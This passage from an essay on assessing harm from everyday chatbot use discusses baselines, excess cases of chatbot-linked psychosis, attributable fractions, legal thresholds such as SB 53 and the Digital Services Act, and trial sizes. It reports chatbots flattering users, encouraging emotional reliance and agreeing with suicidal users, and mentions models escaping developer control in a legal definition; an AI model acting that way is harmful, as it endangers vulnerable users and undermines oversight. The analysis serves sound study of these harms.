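The argument is sound, but it only shows that evidence is missing. Good replies don't prove that years of use are safe, but Li, Jiang and Liu accept that the lack of proof doesn't suggest such use is harmful. Applied strictly, their standard could also delay almost any product, because evidence about ten years of use takes ten years to gather. They answer that the evidence required should be in proportion to the role a company offers. A tool for one isolated task needs much less than a chatbot sold as a companion or permanent adviser.

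*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google and two universities, similarly calls for their field to move from short tests of text to long-term measurement of how users change, with methods borrowed from the social sciences. Transcripts aren't enough for this because, as Li, Jiang and Liu point out, they don't include the advice a user gets from other people or what she makes of the chatbot's replies. Simulated users can't supply the missing information, because a program that acts out growing dependence doesn't show that a person would become dependent.

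#### The privacy cost

A year of someone's conversations with a chatbot may reveal her illnesses, her debts and her opinion of her husband. To find out whether the chatbot is harming her, a company would have to read the material she would least want it to see. Li, Jiang and Liu warn that concern about long-term harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and they ask for consent, limited retention and no more data than the purpose requires. Sharma and colleagues analysed single transcripts because of privacy restrictions. Moore and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to donate their logs, which left them with a small and unusual sample.

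Developers are trying compromises. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, the notes and related training improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The system so far covers only these acute dangers. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions, but not dependence.

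Answering the question about the 18% and the 1% would take much less information. A developer could keep a count of flagged conversations for each account and delete the text. The count would show whether the same people keep appearing, though it would still be sensitive and would reflect the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests that studying users could help it respond to sustained patterns.

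### Whole populations

Some changes are invisible even in one person's complete history. A loss of variety, as in the four proposals for the railway station, is visible only when someone compares different people.

This comparison requires many people but little information from each. One answer from each of 1,000 people gives 499,500 pairs, which is plenty for the measures of variety that researchers use. Because researchers don't need to know what else those people asked, a population study of homogenisation can intrude much less on privacy than collecting each person's history of use. The sample must be representative, and it should include users of different chatbots and people who use none. A single developer can't assemble such a sample from its own records. The rates that Sharma and colleagues found, for example, apply only to Claude, and mostly to a model that Anthropic has since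 replaced.

Population records also include people like the brother, who never open a chatbot but may suffer because others do. If estrangement became more common across a country, he would be counted. But the records wouldn't show whether chatbots were responsible, and people quarrel for many other reasons. Before treating a rise as harm from AI, an assessor would have to work out how many excess cases there were and whether AI use could explain them.

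### Matching the unit to the harm

The person is the best unit for harm that adds up across separate people, such as harm from sycophantic advice. The assessor wants to know how many people lost a sibling, a marriage or their savings, so a person who received 20 bad answers but lost one brother should count once. Conversation rates are useful for comparing two versions of a model because they respond quickly to changes in its behaviour. They can substitute for a count of people only when each person has roughly one relevant conversation.

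To assess harm that builds up in one person, such as dependence, the assessor needs both the history of use and facts about the person's life. Transcripts can show that a woman asks the chatbot about everything, but not whether she still calls her friends as often as before. If a survey finds that she has stopped calling them, the assessor still needs the history of use to tell whether her reliance on the chatbot came first.

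For homogenised opinion, and for errors that many people make at once, the assessor has to study the population.

Assessors don't have to collect the most intrusive data about everybody. Message tests are cheap enough to run before every release, and a sample of conversations can show which topics deserve attention. If the rate is 8% for relationship advice and below 1% for software development, researchers can invite a few thousand people who ask for relationship advice to join a longer study, and they don't need to recruit programmers. Incident reports can alert researchers to harms that no one had thought to test for. One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, but collecting more reports wouldn't show how often it does.

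## Choosing the baseline

An assessor who has decided what to count also needs a baseline. For the novice who wants a weapon, the baseline is the same novice with the tools of 2021. Ordinary users rarely have such a fixed goal. A lonely widower who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night, for example, might otherwise ring his daughter, watch videos, join a choir or lie awake. The assessor therefore has to ask what he would have done without the chatbot and how he would have fared.

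### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

Marginal risk is the difference that AI makes to a risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) uses this idea to examine how much AI models that anyone can download add to the risk of intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessor using the paper's framework identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could reduce it, and states their assumptions.

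By this standard, six of the seven published misuse analyses they examined were incomplete. A model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a germ adds little risk, and an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. But downloadable image models made it much easier for people without special skills to create sexual images of someone they know, so they added considerable risk. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

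Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk or count the cost of withholding the model. That omission is manageable when the user is a terrorist, since nobody wants to preserve the help he gets. In the widower's case, the same conversation may comfort him and keep him from his friends, so the assessor needs both sides:

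net harm = (harm with AI − harm under baseline) − (benefit with AI − benefit under baseline)

Suppose 1,000 lonely people start confiding in a chatbot, and 40 of them would otherwise have had a breakdown within a year. In this invented example, the chatbot prevents 15 of those breakdowns but causes breakdowns in 10 other people, so the total falls from 40 to 35. An assessor should report both the 10 breakdowns caused and the change in the total. If she counted only the 10, she would want to withdraw a product that prevents more breakdowns than it causes. If she looked only at the total, she would overlook the 10 people who would have been well without the chatbot and who gain nothing from the help it gave others.

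### One widower, five baselines

#### No AI

The evidence that companions help comes mainly from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-3, with another person online, on YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after, and the table gives the averages.

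| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

All of these changes except the one for YouTube were statistically significant. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, but the results held when they included those people.

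In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute conversations with a GPT-4 chatbot. Their loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before each session to 30.7 after it (*d* = 0.20). Another 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. They were lonelier than the chatbot users were just after a chat, but loneliness declined at a similar rate in both groups over the week. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily questions may have felt like a sign of care. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness each day, but there was no clear evidence that these reductions accumulated.

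So the widower is better off spending a quarter of an hour with the chatbot than sitting alone. But *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that giving up AI for two weeks made people less lonely. Both results can be true because "no AI" meant different things. The people doing nothing had to avoid other people, pets and devices, while those who gave up AI for two weeks could ring a friend.

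#### The human adviser

In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot and the human stranger each reduced loneliness by about 7 points. A study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. But people in the human group had met someone face to face beforehand, and the AI companion may have had no memory of earlier conversations.

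The widower's daughter might well do better than a stranger, but she may be asleep when he wants to talk. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports surveys in which most people ranked constant availability and accessibility as their top reasons for using chatbots for mental health. He is even less likely to have turned to a disinterested stranger, the comparison Cheng and colleagues chose, than to her.

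His real alternative is a mixture. Suppose that without the chatbot he would see his daughter one night in five, watch videos on three and do nothing on one, and that these evenings would leave him with loneliness scores of 20, 30 and 45. His average would be

(0.2 × 20) + (0.6 × 30) + (0.2 × 45) = 31

A chatbot that leaves a man's loneliness score at 27 every night is an improvement. But if he would otherwise have seen his daughter three nights in five and watched videos on the other two, his average score would have been 24, and the chatbot would leave him lonelier.

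#### A search engine or social media

In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot relieved people's loneliness more than YouTube did. Over three weeks, a companion and another on-screen pastime had similar results in the word-game trial mentioned earlier, which Guingrich and Graziano (2025) report in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked people to spend at least ten minutes a day on one of two websites with similar designs, rewards and advertisements, so that the main difference was the companion itself.

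Matching older technology is a low standard if the older technology does harm. De Freitas and colleagues mention research suggesting that social media might increase loneliness. If it does, a chatbot that increased loneliness by the same amount would have zero marginal risk compared with social media, even though it made its users lonelier.

#### The previous model

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that, in real use, an updated GPT-5 gave about 80% fewer replies that broke the company's guidelines on emotional reliance than the 15 August version did. If the widower says he prefers talking to an AI, the newer model is more likely to tell him that it can add to what people give him but shouldn't replace them. The chatbot has improved compared with the older version, but this baseline doesn't show whether an hour with it every night is good for him.

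A model can also improve much and still perform poorly. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT prompts with and without signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). With the free version, the odds of a reply being rated less appropriate were 43 times as high when the prompt showed signs of psychosis. With a newer paid version, GPT-5 Auto, less appropriate replies were still nine times as common for those prompts.

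#### The trend before chatbots

Many people were lonely before ChatGPT was released. De Freitas and colleagues cite estimates from 2017 and 2021 that put chronic loneliness in the United States at 30% to 60% of people, and they say the number is increasing. Because that range is so wide, a survey that found 45% today would be little evidence of how chatbots had affected loneliness.

For one widower, the relevant trend is the usual course of grief. If widowers typically become less lonely in their second year and he doesn't, the chatbot may have harmed him even though he feels no worse than when he started using it.

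| Baseline | What the widower does in the comparison | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Sits alone for 15 minutes | Better |
| No AI | Finds other things to do for two weeks | Probably worse |
| Human adviser | Talks to his daughter | Probably worse, if she is available |
| Search engine or social media | Spends the hour on videos or games | Better that evening, about the same after three weeks |
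| Previous model | Talks to last year's chatbot | Better |
| Trend before chatbots | Grieves as widowers did before 2022 | Unknown |

The baseline should depend on the decision the assessor is helping someone make. A developer about to release an update needs to compare it with the previous model. The widower's daughter, wondering whether to talk him out of the habit, needs to know how he would otherwise spend his evenings. A legislature considering a ban on companion apps needs the full mix of things people would turn to instead, and a health ministry trying to explain a rise in breakdowns needs the earlier trend.

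### Half a million people in crisis

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Mania is a state of unusually high energy, often with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. The post gives only percentages, but Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is 560,000 people, the figure given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

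OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new rate for psychosis or mania. *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) applied the old rate to the new total to get 630,000 people. The extra 70,000 come entirely from ChatGPT's growth. The paper also puts the number of such messages at 2.4 million a week, which is ten times too high by its own figures, since 0.01% of 2.4 billion is 240,000.

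Half a million people in crisis sounds like an epidemic, but any group of 800 million people includes many who are seriously ill. The assessor wants the excess cases:

excess cases = observed cases − cases expected under the baseline

Nobody has measured the expected number for ChatGPT's users, but health records give a rough starting point. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026) describes a study of 12.2 million people in Ontario, Canada, about 1% of whom had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. The same share of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be 8 million people. If 5% of them would show signs of illness in their writing in a typical week, regardless of any chatbot's influence, the expected number is 400,000, and OpenAI's count is 160,000 above it. If the share is 10%, the expected number is 800,000, and OpenAI's count is 240,000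 below it.

Both shares are invented, and the 8 million is uncertain too. In northern Finland, 1.9% of people born in 1986 had developed psychosis by the age of 27, according to *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors*. People who are ill may use ChatGPT either more or less than others, and some people have mania without a psychotic disorder. Also, if OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be errors.

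The OpenAI figure therefore can't show whether ChatGPT makes people ill. It is more useful as a rough guide to how many people each week may need a careful answer, whatever the cause of their distress.

### What medical records show

Diagnoses are better evidence of illness than a classifier's labels on messages. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the mental health records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026 for "AI psychosis", which it defines as chatbot use that made psychosis worse. It found 28 cases, or 0.013% of the patients.

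The researchers write that their estimate "converges with" OpenAI's. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their figure is a share of one hospital's mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of all users in one week and of all messages.

The case details are more informative. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers judged that a chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. A count of excess cases could miss most of the 18, because people who were already becoming ill might have become cases anyway. The chatbot may still have made their illness worse or brought on a breakdown sooner.

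Of the 28 cases, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers only a little over half of the study, but ChatGPT also gained users during those years, and clinicians became more likely to ask about it. A similar search in Denmark found a clear increase in notes about harmful chatbot use. The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard attributed part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. He also suspected that far more cases had gone undetected. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains that doctors there don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, and that some of the patients might have got worse without using a chatbot.

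A survey can reach people who never see a psychiatrist. *In Search of AI Psychosis*, by lennxa, summarises one by the blogger Scott Alexander, who received 4,156 responses to questions about psychosis among the respondents' friends and family. He estimated that AI psychosis affects 1 in 100,000 people a year on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. Among 800 million users, that would be 8,000 to 80,000 people. The respondents had to judge whether a chatbot was responsible, and few can have known what would have happened without it.

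Neither hospital study measured whether psychosis had become more common, so neither gives a number of excess cases. To calculate one, an assessor would need the rate of new diagnoses in a whole population and would have to allow for the earlier trend. In Ontario, that rate rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, while it was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50. The 60% rise is about 1.8% a year. If the trend continued, the rate in the younger group would be about 7% higher in 2026 than in 2022 even without chatbots.

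Part of the Ontario trend may reflect earlier diagnosis. According to the University of Ottawa, people born in the early 1990s were 74% more likely to have a diagnosis by age 20 than those born in the late 1970s, but only 37.5% more likely by age 30. Similarly, if chatbots brought some breakdowns forward by a year, the records would show excess cases at first and a shortfall later.

### The share of cases due to AI

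Epidemiologists often express excess cases as a share of all cases. The population attributable fraction is the proportion that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to the cause:

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed, and *RR*, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. Take a million people, half of whom use chatbots, and a crisis that affects 1 in 1,000 non-users each year. If the relative risk is 1.1, there are 500 crises among the non-users and 550 among the users. Without chatbots there would have been 1,000 in all instead of 1,050, so the fraction is 50 out of 1,050:

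(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 4.8%

Each user's yearly risk has risen only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. A randomised trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In Ontario, the existing trend among teenagers would produce the same 5% rise in less than three years. Trials and a casual look at the records could therefore both miss an effect that causes one crisis in 21.

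A small group at high risk can account for a similar share of cases to a large group at slightly higher risk, so the assessor has to decide what counts as exposure. If only 1% of people used chatbots so heavily that their risk was five times as high, 3.8% of cases would be attributable to chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, though some of these come from surveys of chatbot users only. If 25% of people were exposed and their risk was 1.1 times as high, 2.4% of cases would be attributable to chatbot use.

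### When the distress comes first

The formula gives the share of cases that AI causes only if the relative risk reflects the effect of AI and nothing else. People in distress seek out chatbots, as lonely people may, and this can badly distort the estimated share. In a hypothetical population, 1% of people are already becoming ill, and every crisis occurs in this group. Three-quarters of the group use a chatbot, compared with half of everyone else, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Users are then about three times as likely as non-users to have a crisis. An assessor who put that ratio into the formula would wrongly attribute half of all crises to the chatbot.

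The evidence on psychosis is open to this objection. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) relies on a survey taken at one time, so it can't show whether people's psychosis risk or their AI use came first. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the reported cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

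As with loneliness, causation may run in both directions in the same person. UCSF (2026) describes a planned study with Stanford University that could help establish the order of events by comparing patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records.

Model updates offer another way around the problem. When a developer updates a chatbot, millions of people get the new version within days, and the timing does not depend on their health. Researchers could compare emergency admissions among users before and after a major update. This would measure only the effect of the update, not the effect of having chatbots at all. The new version would also have to stay in use long enough to affect admissions, and the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted only a few days.

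### When nobody is left to compare

To estimate the relative risk of AI use, an assessor needs a comparison group of people who don't use it. That group is shrinking, especially among the young. Vilcarino (2026), in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*, reports that the vast majority of young people now use chatbots. The teenagers who don't may have stricter parents, less money or stronger principles than their classmates, and any of these could affect their mental health.

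If everyone used AI and the true relative risk were 1.1, the attributable fraction would be 9.1%, almost twice as high as if half the population used it. But, as in Rose's imagined population of smokers, there would be no unexposed people left for the comparison needed to estimate the relative risk.

Researchers can recreate a no-AI group by asking people to stop, as the deactivation trial did. This shows what happens when someone stops using AI for a while, which is different from never having had it. The widower may have lost touch with his friends during a year of nightly conversations with the chatbot, so his first fortnight without it could be miserable. An assessor who compared his mood with and without the chatbot would conclude that it was good for him. The more dependent a chatbot had made its users, the better it could look in such a test. His choir may also have closed because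 other members were at home talking to chatbots, and it won't reopen just because he stops.

As non-users disappear, comparisons between models will become more important, because a developer can still assign versions at random. But small changes can add up from one version to the next, as they could with the novice's tools. Ten updates that each made users 2% more reliant would together raise reliance by 22%. A developer can guard against this by testing every new version against the same old model. Outside researchers would find it easier to use a downloadable model for this. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire their closed models, whereas nobody can recall the copies of an open one.

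## Setting the threshold

Even if an assessor counts the right people, compares them with the right baseline and finds that a chatbot causes 500 extra breakdowns a year, somebody still has to decide whether 500 is too many. When the risk is a novice who wants a weapon, the threshold is whether the model has a dangerous ability, but that can't work here because almost any model can flatter a user. Lawmakers have mostly set the threshold at a number of casualties or a number of users.

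### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm meeting three conditions.

1. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion.
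2. The harm arises from "a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

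Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people in one afternoon. Now suppose 60 people in different towns take their own lives over a year, each after a chatbot agreed that nobody would miss them. If the model materially contributed to every death, the toll is the same in both cases, but the first meets the definition and the second almost certainly doesn't.

None of the three laws defines "incident" on its own, so a lawyer might argue that all 60 suicides arose from a single incident, such as the release of a faulty update. Even then, the third condition would rule them out, because deliberately encouraging a suicide is a crime in California but isn't one of the listed crimes.

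SB 53 could also be read to count deaths from separate incidents, because there is no comma before "arising from a single incident" and the phrase might limit only the property damage. But the three kinds of model behaviour are attached to the same phrase, so on that reading the law would cover 50 deaths to which a model contributed in any way. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated concern about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also takes the New York definition to require harm from a single incident.

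Earlier drafts could more easily have covered harm that accumulates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 version of the bill that required 100 casualties but allowed them to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A year of similar conversations might count as a course of conduct, but it would still have had to involve a "dangerous capability", and the draft's list of these resembled the final one. In New York, the State Senate's original bill also required 100 casualties, and Cooley reports that the 2026 amendment added the single-incident wording. Both states therefore lowered the number of victims required but narrowed the ways the harm could occur.

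The reporting rules are also written for discrete events. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, and the report must give the date of the incident. Gradual harm, such as a woman slowly ceasing to call her friends, has no single date to report. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the auditors will check whether a company has complied with the law's requirements, so they have no reason to look for harm outside the definition.

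This narrowness is defensible in laws about rare disasters, and California regulates companion chatbots separately. SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of these chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it sets no limit on how many users may come to harm.

### Forty-five million users

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets its threshold by audience size. It places extra duties on an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated it. The company must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design of its service or the way people use it, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being. It must do this every year and before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.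 It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

These duties apply even if no one has identified an attacker or an incident. The company must consider deliberate manipulation of the service as one influence on risk, alongside its algorithms, advertising and data handling.

The duties will soon apply to at least part of ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 31 August 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use its search function in the EU are only some of its users there. An ordinary chat may involve no web search, and it is unsettled whether the chat function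 counts as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the company might have to examine how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it advises a woman about her brother.

The number of users is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a companion app has two million lonely users and makes 5% of them, or 100,000 people, seriously worse off, while an online dictionary has 50 million users and harms nobody. Only the dictionary is above the threshold. A user threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies must look for harm, because a defect in a widely used product can hurt many people. But it can't show how much harm is too much, and the Digital Services Act gives no figure for that.

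Without such a figure, the yearly assessments could become a routine that changes little. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview of these risks by the EU's board of digital regulators as largely a descriptive compilation. Outside researchers may produce better assessments. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's countermeasures are adequate.

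The EU's AI Act also regulates "systemic risk" but uses the term differently. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the act, counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities". The chairs who led the drafting take this to mean capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Companies must consider public mental health when they list risks, and the number of users counts as a possible source of risk. But if a model from 2024 can flatter people as well as the latest one, the risk from flattery is not specific to high-impact capabilities and would not count as systemic.

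Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks. One of them, harmful manipulation, comes closer to covering harm from ordinary use. The code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", particularly over several turns and where people can't detect the influence. This would cover an owner who secretly makes a chatbot favour a political party. A chatbot's tendency to agree with everyone is not obviously strategic, because it emerged from raters liking it. Companies must keep reducing each risk until it is acceptable, as CSET explains, but they write their own criteria for what is acceptable.

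### Limits that need no culprit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, sets limits on risk without first asking who is to blame. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, starts with individual risk, the chance that a particular person will die from the hazard in a year. For a member of the public, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

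These limits suit a chemical plant with a few thousand neighbours. A chatbot with a billion users could kill 1,000 people a year and still be at the boundary of what is broadly acceptable:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it could kill 100,000.

The HSE therefore looks at societal risk as well, meaning the risk of an accident that kills many people together. It proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Engineers often show such risks on a frequency-number curve, which plots, for each number of deaths *N*, how often they expect an accident that kills at least *N* people. A well-known Dutch guideline for industrial sites, which applies from ten deaths upwards, draws the limit at

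maximum frequency per year = 0.001 ÷ *N*²

Under the guideline, an accident with at least ten deaths may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths at most once in ten million years. The larger accident must be a hundred times rarer, although it kills only ten times as many people, because the guideline treats 100 deaths in one accident as worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each.

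A thousand separate suicides would appear on such a curve as 1,000 events with one death each and none with ten or more, so the part of the chart where the limit applies would be empty. The curve is much better suited to the thousand doctors who all follow one faulty model, since their patients fall ill together. For harm spread over separate people, the HSE's middle band is more useful. There, the operator has to make any improvement that is worth its cost. A developer that can make its model less flattering by adjusting its training would have to do so, even if nobody could prove that the total harm had passed some limit.

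#### How drug regulators handle rare harms

Drug regulators expect to miss rare harms before approval, so they keep watching afterwards. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance. After doctors began to report cases, health officials suspended the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000.

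The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants. These vaccines also seem to cause a few extra cases of bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants, but regulators have kept them on the market because they prevent far more illness than they cause. Even RotaShield might have saved many lives in poorer countries, where the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year. The acceptable amount of harm therefore depends on the benefit, and can differ from one group to another. A chatbot that causes one breakdown per 10,000 users might be worth having for isolated widowers but not for teenagers with plenty of friends.

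The comparison with drugs has limits. A vaccine has the same formula for years, whereas a developer may replace a model before enough reports have come in to judge it. Doctors also record which vaccine a child received, but an emergency department is unlikely to know which version of a chatbot a patient was using.

### Four designs for a chatbot

These examples suggest four ways to set a threshold for AI. To compare them, suppose that a chatbot causes one extra serious case per 100,000 users each year, as the previous model did, and that the number of users grows from ten million to a billion. Both the rate and the limits in the table are invented.

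| Design | Rule | Ten million users, 100 extra cases | One billion users, 10,000 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the rate | No more than 2 extra cases per 100,000 users | Passes | Passes |
| Ceiling on the total | No more than 1,000 extra cases | Passes | Fails |
| No worsening | No more harmful than the previous model | Passes | Passes |
| Trigger for investigation | An inquiry after 50 suspected cases | Inquiry | Inquiry |

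A ceiling on the rate applies equally to large and small companies and gives each user the same protection. But an average can hide a badly affected minority. The HSE deals with a similar problem by estimating the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who is always at home near the plant. A regulator could set the limit for a teenager who talks to an AI companion every night instead of for the average user.

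The ceiling on the total responds to what society as a whole suffers, but it has odd effects on companies. In the example, the chatbot becomes unacceptable merely because more people use it. If ten companies with 100 million users each offered the same product, each would cause 1,000 cases and comply, although the total would still be 10,000. And if the regulator made one company turn users away, they might go to a worse chatbot. A total works better as a way to decide how strict the rate should be:

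permitted rate = tolerable total ÷ number of users

If the tolerable total is 1,000 and all companies together have a billion users, the permitted rate is one in a million. Every company then faces the same limit, and it becomes stricter as chatbots spread.

Under a rule against worsening, the assessor compares a new model with the previous one and doesn't have to work out what people would have done without a chatbot. The rule also accepts whatever harm the previous model already did. The *Safety & Security Chapter* has a version of this rule, which lets a company do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full assessment itself. This guards against a long series of small deteriorations, because a model that skipped part of the assessment can't serve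 as the reference for the next one. But an older model can qualify without the full assessment if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so a model that nobody had checked for its effects on lonely people might qualify.

New models tend to improve in one way and get worse in another. Claude Sonnet 5 flattered people less than its predecessor but was too discouraging slightly more often. A rule against any worsening would have blocked its release and left users with the more flattering model. Someone has to decide in advance how much of one fault is worth accepting to reduce another.

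A threshold that triggers an investigation needs the least evidence, because an unnecessary inquiry does much less damage than an unnecessary ban. But investigating can also become a way to put off a decision indefinitely, so the rule should name the investigator, set a deadline, and require the developer to fix the problem or justify leaving it if the inquiry confirms the harm.

### What companies test before release

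At least two leading developers test for some of these problems. OpenAI has tested new models for sycophancy since the failed GPT-4o update of April 2025. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future releases, and its September 2026 report on Astra included emotional reliance results for users under 18. Anthropic publishes sycophancy results for its Claude models.

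OpenAI has made the clearer commitment to act on a bad result, since it promised after the GPT-4o episode that behavioural problems could block a launch. OpenAI did not specify what score would block one, so the decision depends on the reviewers' judgement. That may be sensible while the tests are crude, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise. Anthropic compares Claude models with one another, which shows whether sycophancy has fallen but not what level would be too high.

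Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It is a standard capability threshold, covering models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered could stay well below the threshold.

### Sixteen million people in each group

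A threshold is useful only if somebody can tell when a product has crossed it. Suppose that 1.0 in 10,000 people have a psychotic episode in a given year without a new chatbot and 1.1 in 10,000 do with it. Researchers usually want a trial with 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people they need in each group is about

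(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00010 + 0.00011) ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 16.5 million

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.00001 is the difference between the two rates. With groups of this size, researchers would expect about 1,650 cases without the chatbot and 1,810 with it. Chance typically makes two such counts differ by about 60, so most trials would detect a gap of 165. With a million people in each group, researchers would expect 100 cases without the chatbot and 110 with it. Chance would typically make those counts differ by about 15, so the trial would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting the effect.

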